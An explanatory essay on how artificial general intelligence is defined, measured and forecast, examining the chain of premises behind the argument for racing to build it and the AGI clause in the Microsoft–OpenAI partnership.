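# AGI definitions, AGI forecasts and the case for racing to build it

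## The argument for racing to AGI and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how good the humans in the comparison have to be, or how much the system must do without supervision. Even so, several leading AI companies, together worth more than $1 trillion, say they are racing towards AGI (Fortune, 2026).

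The case for hurrying rests on a chain of claims about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will do for whoever has it. Companies and officials seldom set out the whole chain in one place. Assembled from their statements and given its best shape, it runs like this:

1. AGI is an identifiable achievement. Some system will have it where earlier systems did not, and informed people will be able to tell.
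2. It is near: years away, not decades.
3. Present methods will reach it. Bigger models, more data, more computing power and the refinements that laboratories already make every few months are enough.
4. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
5. Rivals are racing for it too, and will not stop.

If all that is true, a careful company or a democratic government that holds back only changes who has AGI and does nothing to prevent it, so the responsible course is to build it fast.

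This argument draws on claims that AI developers and policy researchers have made. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI's cognitive abilities have risen smoothly while the public mood has swung, and that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor unaided. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* reproduces both passages. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from RAND, an American policy institute that does not sell AI models, holds that AGI could reshape the global distribution of power. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three possible futures to employees, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

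In Washington, the main argument for racing is rivalry with China. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, argued that every month counts because the US is only six to nine months ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him and then argues against him. Sacks could cite statements by some in China to support his case. Gao Wen, a member of the country's advisory committee on AI strategy, answered American calls to slow down with the words "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

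AI developers now attach conditions to the conclusion that they should race to build AGI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but asked for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond the best human minds) may get ahead of people, and rejected a race with a sole winner. The same day, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei still makes the racing argument, but he now uses it to limit caution, saying that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian quotes him to that effect in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody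 had a clear answer, and without one, "get ahead first" can justify hurrying indefinitely.

### How the premises depend on one another

A system that meets a loose definition of AGI could be built sooner than one that meets a demanding definition, but its benefits would be smaller. An advocate of racing to build AGI can use either definition, but must use the same one for the forecast date and the expected benefits.

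A hypothetical company, Northgate, wants a public loan. In January its chief executive tells the finance minister that AGI means software able to do most office work as well as an average clerk, and he has good evidence that Northgate will have it in eighteen months. In March he brings the loan papers and describes AGI as a system that outperforms every weapons laboratory on Earth, saying that the first country to have it will have nobody to fear. The minister signs because he thinks this system is eighteen months away, but the forecast was only for the office software, and he has no date for the more powerful system.

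This can happen without anyone lying, because usage has drifted in the same way. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how people have come to conflate generality with superhuman intelligence, although the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text, like the one behind ChatGPT) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had announced that AGI was already here, since language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If they were right, someone has already been first to AGI in that sense, and it did not let them dominate anybody.

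Participants in the exercises behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* had a role something like a minister's. In the exercises, China pursues a crash programme and an American company asks Washington for support, and the participants found they had to judge the technical claims on both sides. A later RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

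The claim about methods is also in tension with the claim about the prize. If present methods suffice, rivals already know largely how to build AGI, which brings it nearer but shortens the winner's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and reuse techniques that American developers have already proved. Part of China's pace therefore depends on American progress, so China could keep going if the US slowed down and still not pull ahead. And a lead of months is decisive only if something enormous happens within those months, such as AI rapidly improving itself, which needs its own evidence.

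The argument for racing also depends on what the rivals are trying to build. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they are competing to build AGI, and a country that fears losing a race to superintelligence is not yet in one with them.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions the assumption that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. The five premises don't cover this, so the conclusion needs a sixth, that whoever builds AGI first will be able to use it.

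The conclusion depends on all five premises, so small doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives 80% to AGI being identifiable, and 80% to each later premise assuming the earlier ones hold, should give only about 33% (0.8⁵) to all five together. An advocate could reasonably reply that a one-in-three chance of a hostile power dominating the world is enough to act on. That may be right, but it is an argument about weighing risks, so the risks of building AGI in a hurry have to be weighed too.

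### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a talk in 1997. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over from people in essentially any industrial or military operation. The paper warned of an arms race. Its main subject was molecular manufacturing, though Gubrud thought AI alone could lead to much the same dilemmas. He doubted that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead, but he thought rivals' fear of such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

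The phrase was coined a second time around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than *Real AI*. Goertzel emailed friends, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and adds that he learnt of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, but IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007, so the year it began to spread is less certain than the other dates. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term's users wanted to return the field to its original ambition after a decade of chess programs and the like. Joanna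 Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.

Legg went on to co-found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. In August 2010 Hassabis told a conference by San Francisco Bay that he would be talking about ways to build AGI. According to a magazine profile reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he paused before saying this and seemed to realise that he was saying it out loud. OpenAI later wrote a definition of AGI into its charter.

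### What a forecast of AGI contains

A full forecast spreads probability over dates, which a headline such as "AGI by 2035" leaves out. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2060, leaving 25% for later or never. Her median is 2035, the date by which she gives AGI an even chance of arriving. She is not predicting that it will arrive in that year, so an arrival in 2029 or 2050 would not refute her. For some purposes her 10% matters more than her median. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, want governments to plan for an early AGI as defence planners plan for an attack they think unlikely. A group's median is the middle one of its members' answers, and it can stay the same while those answers move further apart.

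Many forecasts are conditional. Suppose a panellist gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and says that, if it does, her median arrival date is 2060. Her chance of AGI by 2060 is half of 60%, or 30%. A newspaper that reports "expert expects AGI by 2060" overstates her forecast, because the report implies a chance of at least 50%.

Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue, though at varying rates. That assumption is reasonable in a forecast, but it makes the forecast a poor reason for racing. A forecast that AGI is near if everyone keeps spending as they do now can't show that everyone must keep spending. One company may still reason that the others will continue regardless, but governments able to reach an agreement with one another can't use that argument. They need forecasts of how the dates would change under different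 investment, strategy or diplomacy, which Sarma and colleagues recommend but forecasters rarely provide.

Finally, a forecast needs resolution criteria, a written test that decides whether it came true. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition is precise, but no company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the point had been reached. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus need tests that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes their forecast dates earlier, because narrower criteria are easier to meet. Wording can affect forecasts more than anything respondents know about AI. In one survey of researchers, the median date for the full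 automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still be predicting dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it themselves, distinguish between capability, deployment and social change. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps before any test can prove it. It is deployed once people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. Social change begins when the effects can be measured in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

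AI researchers mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The gap may be longer than that. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software spreads over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. These are fair points, though people can try a chatbot without reorganising their work around it.

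Researchers can also ask forecasters about social change directly, without mentioning AGI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel rated the impact of AI in 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, as a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans is at level 10. The panel's expectations rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026. These ratings don't give a date for AGI, because AI could change a great deal without ever meeting anyone's definition of it.

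The same distinction applies to policies. A rule that makes companies hold back finished models for safety testing delays deployment but, as ChinaTalk's article points out, does not slow capability growth.

The racing argument can shift between developing AGI and deploying it, just as it can shift between definitions of AGI. Amodei's evidence that AGI is near concerns capability, but a decisive advantage would usually also require enough deployment to grow an economy or re-equip an army. A country could develop AGI a year before its rivals and still deploy it after them. Some capabilities, however, matter before anyone releases them widely. Sarma and colleagues name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as fields where systems well short of AGI could already be dangerous. An advocate who relies on these examples has a better case for urgency, but that case is about particular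 capabilities and doesn't depend on the term AGI.

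## The main definitions of AGI and what each one measures

The first premise in the argument for racing is that AGI is an identifiable achievement. To identify it, people need a definition that they can apply to a real system, and whoever writes one has to settle at least six things:

- Which tasks count: all cognitive tasks, most of them, or only those that people pay for?
- Which humans set the standard? A system could match the median adult long before it matched the best physicist.
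- Does physical work count? Gubrud's AGI could take over in a factory or an army, while most recent definitions cover only what a person can do at a computer.
- How much must the system do without supervision?
- Must it keep learning? The book that Legg helped to name required AGI to learn to solve problems it "didn't know about" at its creation, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.
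- Does the definition measure what a system can do, or what it does to the economy?

Even with two options for each, that makes 64 possible definitions.

### Universal intelligence

Legg also tried to define machine intelligence without using humans as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

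Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. Each μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, puzzle or world, that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time, but an intelligent player would change the guess after noticing that the coins were biased.

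K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string generally needs a program about as long as itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

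The formula ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since most environments contain some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment before each action, gets the highest possible score.

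Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because that requires finding the shortest program for each environment. To find it, you would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can tell you which. There are also infinitely many environments, so any real test can only sample them. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

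The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter answer that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to an environment's complexity, and that this number is small if both languages are reasonable. But even 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

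A larger problem for predicting when AGI will arrive is that no point on this scale marks AGI. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would fall on it, and suggested that human brains might not score especially well because they are specialised for human senses. The scale can still indicate a direction, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a hypothetical Υ score in this way to define "progress" in AI.

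### Learning speed

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If a child who has played forty games of chess plays as well as a program that has played ten million, the child is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet doesn't measure intelligence by skill itself because, with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can make a system good at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalise to new ones.

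In simplified form, his measure for a single task is:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, experience is what it has met since, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from both. The full measure averages over a range of tasks. Two programs might reach the same level at the same unfamiliar game with 10 units of priors each. If one needed 10 units of experience and the other needed 990, the first scores 50 times higher. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from this that generality is a matter of degree.

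Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the idea through abstract puzzles that he meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, objects that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to learning efficiency but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of it.

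Chollet's definition fits poorly with the usual reasons for racing to build AGI. His measure divides by experience, so a language model trained on much of the internet could score low and still do most office jobs. Employers and armies care about what a system can do, regardless of how much training data it needed. Learning efficiency starts to matter to them when training data is scarce, as with an unsolved scientific problem or a new kind of weapon.

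### Economic work and "powerful AI"

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures performance at work, which is what an employer would want to know, but "most" could refer to occupations, tasks, working hours or wages. For example, in an economy with ten equally common jobs, software might do six badly paid ones that together earn 30% of the wages. It would then do most of the jobs but not most of the work by value. "Most" could also mean 51% or 95%, and the charter doesn't say whether physical work counts.

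The standard also changes as the economy changes. In 1800 most work in most countries, paid and unpaid, was farming, and machines that no one considers intelligent have since taken over much of it. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and people move on to whatever AI can't yet do. A developer could therefore automate much of the work people do today and still not have automated most of the work that is economically valuable by then.

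Sarma and colleagues call their definition similar to the one in OpenAI's charter, but small differences in wording matter. Theirs requires performance "at or above human level", while the charter requires AI to outperform people. They also say they emphasise measurable task performance over autonomous pursuit of goals, whereas the charter's definition includes "highly autonomous". A system that needed a person to set up and check each job could therefore count as AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

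Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead uses "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. He adds that the computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

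The requirement for many copies makes this a different kind of definition, because it measures the developer's computing capacity as well as what one system can do. The number of copies depends on how many chips the developer has and how much computing each copy needs. A company could build a system that meets Amodei's standard of intelligence but be able to run only a thousand copies, too few for the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from which he expects such large effects.

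### Percentiles of human performance

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Level 0 is no AI. "Emerging" AI is comparable to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, which lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuosos and marks general Virtuoso AI as "not yet achieved".

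Morris and colleagues gave autonomy its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the later stages possible, but people still choose how much to delegate. One hospital could use a system with Expert-level capability only to suggest diagnoses, while another could let the same system order treatment. Separating autonomy from capability improves on OpenAI's definition, which can't describe a very capable system that people allow little autonomy.

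What a percentile means depends on who is in the comparison group. A program could translate Hungarian better than 99% of British adults while knowing only a few hundred words, because hardly any British adults know Hungarian. Reaching the 99th percentile of professional Hungarian translators is much harder. The Levels use adults who have the relevant skill as the comparison group and require that performance on most cognitive tasks, so "most" causes the same problem as in the charter.

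Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on the fourth level, "Exceptional AGI", which it defines as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is more demanding than many other definitions, which a system at the 50th percentile could meet.

In March 2026, Burnell, Legg and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a method of measurement. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give AI systems and people the same private tasks under the same conditions, and outsiders would check the results. The human sample would represent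 adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, which is a lower standard than the skilled adults used in the Levels.

The resulting profile shows what percentage of people in the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. Even if a system beat the median person or reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny, because no sample contains the full range of human ability. They present the framework as a starting point. Existing benchmarks have large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, so most of the tests still have to be written.

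### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that most modern intelligence tests use in some form. The paper scores two models on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and counts a total of 100% as AGI.

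| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one reasoning question, a woman picks up a can of crisps that are mouldy, though nobody could tell by looking at the can. The system has to say whether she is likely to know. To test storage, someone might tell the system an address in the morning and ask for it later in the day, or ask about a film it watched the previous weekend. A trick question about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened, tests whether the system makes things up.

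GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, but neither model scored any points for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that this and other barriers made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. They published no automatic test, but anyone can grade a system by hand against their descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition current, but two graders can reach different totals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its figures from the 2025 table. Those scores describe the models of 2023 and 2025 and can't show how close newer ones have come to 100%.

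The score also lacks a measured human baseline. The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies, so a typical graduate would presumably score less. Burnell and colleagues criticize efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with people. Without one, it's hard to say whether a score of 57% is halfway to an ordinary adult's or considerably closer.

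### How the average changes the verdict

Heron, an invented AI system, scores 100 out of 100 in three of the ten domains, 95 in two, 90 in two, 85 in two and 0 in storing memories. Plover, a second invented system, scores 50 in every domain.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. Heron gets 84 and Plover gets 50, so Heron looks much closer to AGI. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Heron has a zero among its scores, which makes the product zero, so Heron gets 0 while Plover still gets 50, and the ranking reverses.

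The arithmetic mean implies that brilliant mathematics can make up for having no memory, while the geometric mean implies that nothing can. Neither is quite believable, as a small change to Heron shows. If its memory score rises from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean barely moves, from 84 to 84.1, but its geometric mean jumps from 0 to about 59 and overtakes Plover's.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the real scores to argue against the arithmetic mean. He reasons that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because a bottleneck in memory or perception limits everything that depends on it. He therefore averages the results from a range of means, set by an exponent p that runs from 1 (arithmetic) through 0 (geometric) to −1 (harmonic). Lower values of p give weak scores more influence. On this measure, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

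These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. He replaces each with a tiny positive number, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero, and gets 16% for GPT-5. With a number a thousand times smaller, the result would be about 8%, and with a true zero it would be 0%. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and he points out that this is closer to 24% than to 58%, the arithmetic mean he uses for GPT-5. This is weak support, since percentages on different scales can be close without measuring the same thing. These problems don't undermine his central objection, which Hendrycks and colleagues concede. They warn that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

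Giving each domain equal weight also makes the score depend on how you divide up the mind. Storing and retrieving long-term memories are separate domains, so long-term memory gets 20% of the total while on-the-spot reasoning gets 10%. Merging the two memory domains would change GPT-5's score even if its abilities stayed the same. Leaving abilities out can also change the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical, sensory or specialised domains from the version of the psychological theory they use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality, so a perfect mind without a body could get no more than 50%.

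*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging by setting a minimum for every family of abilities. A system reaches a level only if its worst performance in each family meets that family's minimum. Strength in mathematics therefore can't make up for weakness in memory, and scoring a single point in memory isn't enough either, though someone still has to choose the minimums.

### Uneven ability

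Intelligence tests can usefully summarize a person's abilities in a single number because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on the others. An AI system can be strong in one ability and very weak in another, to a degree rarely seen in people. GPT-5 is good at mathematics but can't retain a new name overnight, a combination that in a person would be a sign of a neurological disorder. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", and Melanie Mitchell used the word in the title of her Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*.

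A system with uneven abilities won't meet all the definitions at once. It may meet those that depend on its best abilities years before it meets those that depend on its worst. People may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about everything the system can do.

Researchers disagree about whether tests of AI should give credit for workarounds. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like crediting a person with more intelligence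 for owning a calculator. A model that relies on stored records could therefore do poorly on memory by the first method and well by the second. People will use the complete system, so testing it is more useful for forecasting what AI will do in offices and armies. But evaluators would have to test it over weeks, because a workaround that succeeds for an afternoon may fail on a longer project.

### Whether to keep the term

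Some researchers conclude that the term does more harm than good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps in setting research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. One is the illusion of consensus, where people believe they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is generality debt, where developers put off hard decisions about what a technology is for because a general system will supposedly do everything. They want the field to pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, though people would disagree at least as much about whether a system had met that goal as they do about AGI.

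Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and his co-authors question whether humans are general at all in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). If they aren't, matching them is an odd test of generality. The paper proposes aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. This definition puts learning at the centre, as Chollet does, and doesn't require one system to be good at everything at once, but "important" is no more precise than "most".

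Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear outline from far away but not from close up. She says the definitions have diverged partly because AI has improved unevenly across tasks. She prefers to watch for specific milestones and is more hopeful about the term "superintelligence". One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already spreading.

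The best defence of the term AGI is that most useful words have imprecise boundaries. Middle age has no exact starting day, yet a fifty-year-old is middle-aged and a ten-year-old isn't. A pocket calculator is not AGI on anyone's definition, and a system that surpassed every human at every task would be AGI on nearly all of them. Legg and Hutter make a related point about randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has none. The definition is still useful, because a sequence built to pass a particular set of tests could be far from random. Similarly, if AGI were defined by a list of benchmarks, a system built to pass them might not be generally intelligent.

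Sarma and colleagues provide some evidence that the definitions measure something in common. Forecast dates for several of them have moved earlier together, though by very different amounts. That could also reflect a shared mood among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who use the same definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often disagree sharply about timelines, so dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't end the disagreement.

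This defence works better for general conversation than for a race to build AGI. People can talk sensibly about middle age without setting an exact boundary, but a government spending money to reach AGI first would need to know what counts as reaching it. Narrower terms are more useful for that purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues define several, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen, AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can carry out all of AI research without human help. They say these systems could arrive before or after AGI.

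### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which four academics, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answer yes. They write that once people make fair comparisons and set aside a bias towards human ways of thinking, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they test for breadth, meaning competence across many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher and one of the four, argues that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor superintelligence.

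That last point is fair, because no human is perfect or expert in everything, and critics who demand both of a machine would have to say that people lack general intelligence too. Still, whether current AI counts as AGI depends on the definition. Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored a leading model of the same generation at 57%, largely because of weaknesses such as its lack of lasting memory. Chen and colleagues count what current AI can do across many fields, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also require each of the abilities human thought relies on.

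The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. "General intelligence" can describe any mind that handles many kinds of problem, while "artificial general intelligence", as companies use it, usually also involves expectations about replacing workers or transforming the economy. Someone can therefore accept that today's AI has general intelligence and still reject any conclusion about artificial general intelligence.

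Two letters to *Nature* challenged the comment's reliance on behaviour. One states its conclusion in its title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In the other, Vannacci argues that judging people and language models by their outputs treats the two as equally mysterious, even though people designed the models and know how they work. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that our ignorance of how human thought works doesn't entitle us to claim ignorance about systems we built.

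Vannacci is right that engineers know how they train a language model to predict text, but they know much less about what the model has learnt, so the asymmetry is smaller than he suggests. His objection also conflicts with most definitions of AGI, since Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, and Burnell and colleagues choose to measure what a system accomplishes rather than how. Whether such a system thinks is a serious philosophical question, but it matters much less to a government worried about a rival's AI, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the program that planned it was thinking.

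## AGI in contracts, charters and product launches

For nearly seven years, the terms of a multibillion-dollar partnership depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Companies whose payments stop at AGI need a more precise definition than philosophers do, because they have to know when it has been reached.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI offered to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from that announcement onwards. OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any AGI system. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI on this rule and asks what it means for six directors to decide this on behalf of the world.

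The rule's charitable purpose was to leave OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that served humanity best. It also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion by October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the figure comes from documents OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder reported that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

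The $100 billion profit threshold is a strange definition of intelligence. A program that only placed advertisements might earn that much, while a system that could do any human job might earn very little if rivals sold the same thing. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay what it owed. But the parties could still dispute whether a system is "able to generate" the profits, because accountants can't audit profits that a system could make but hasn't.

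On 28 October 2025, as OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional company, it and Microsoft announced a change to the procedure in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or describe the test. In February 2026 they confirmed that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published the same terms on its blog.

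| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; access to 2032, including models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the only outlet for developers' access to OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
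| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

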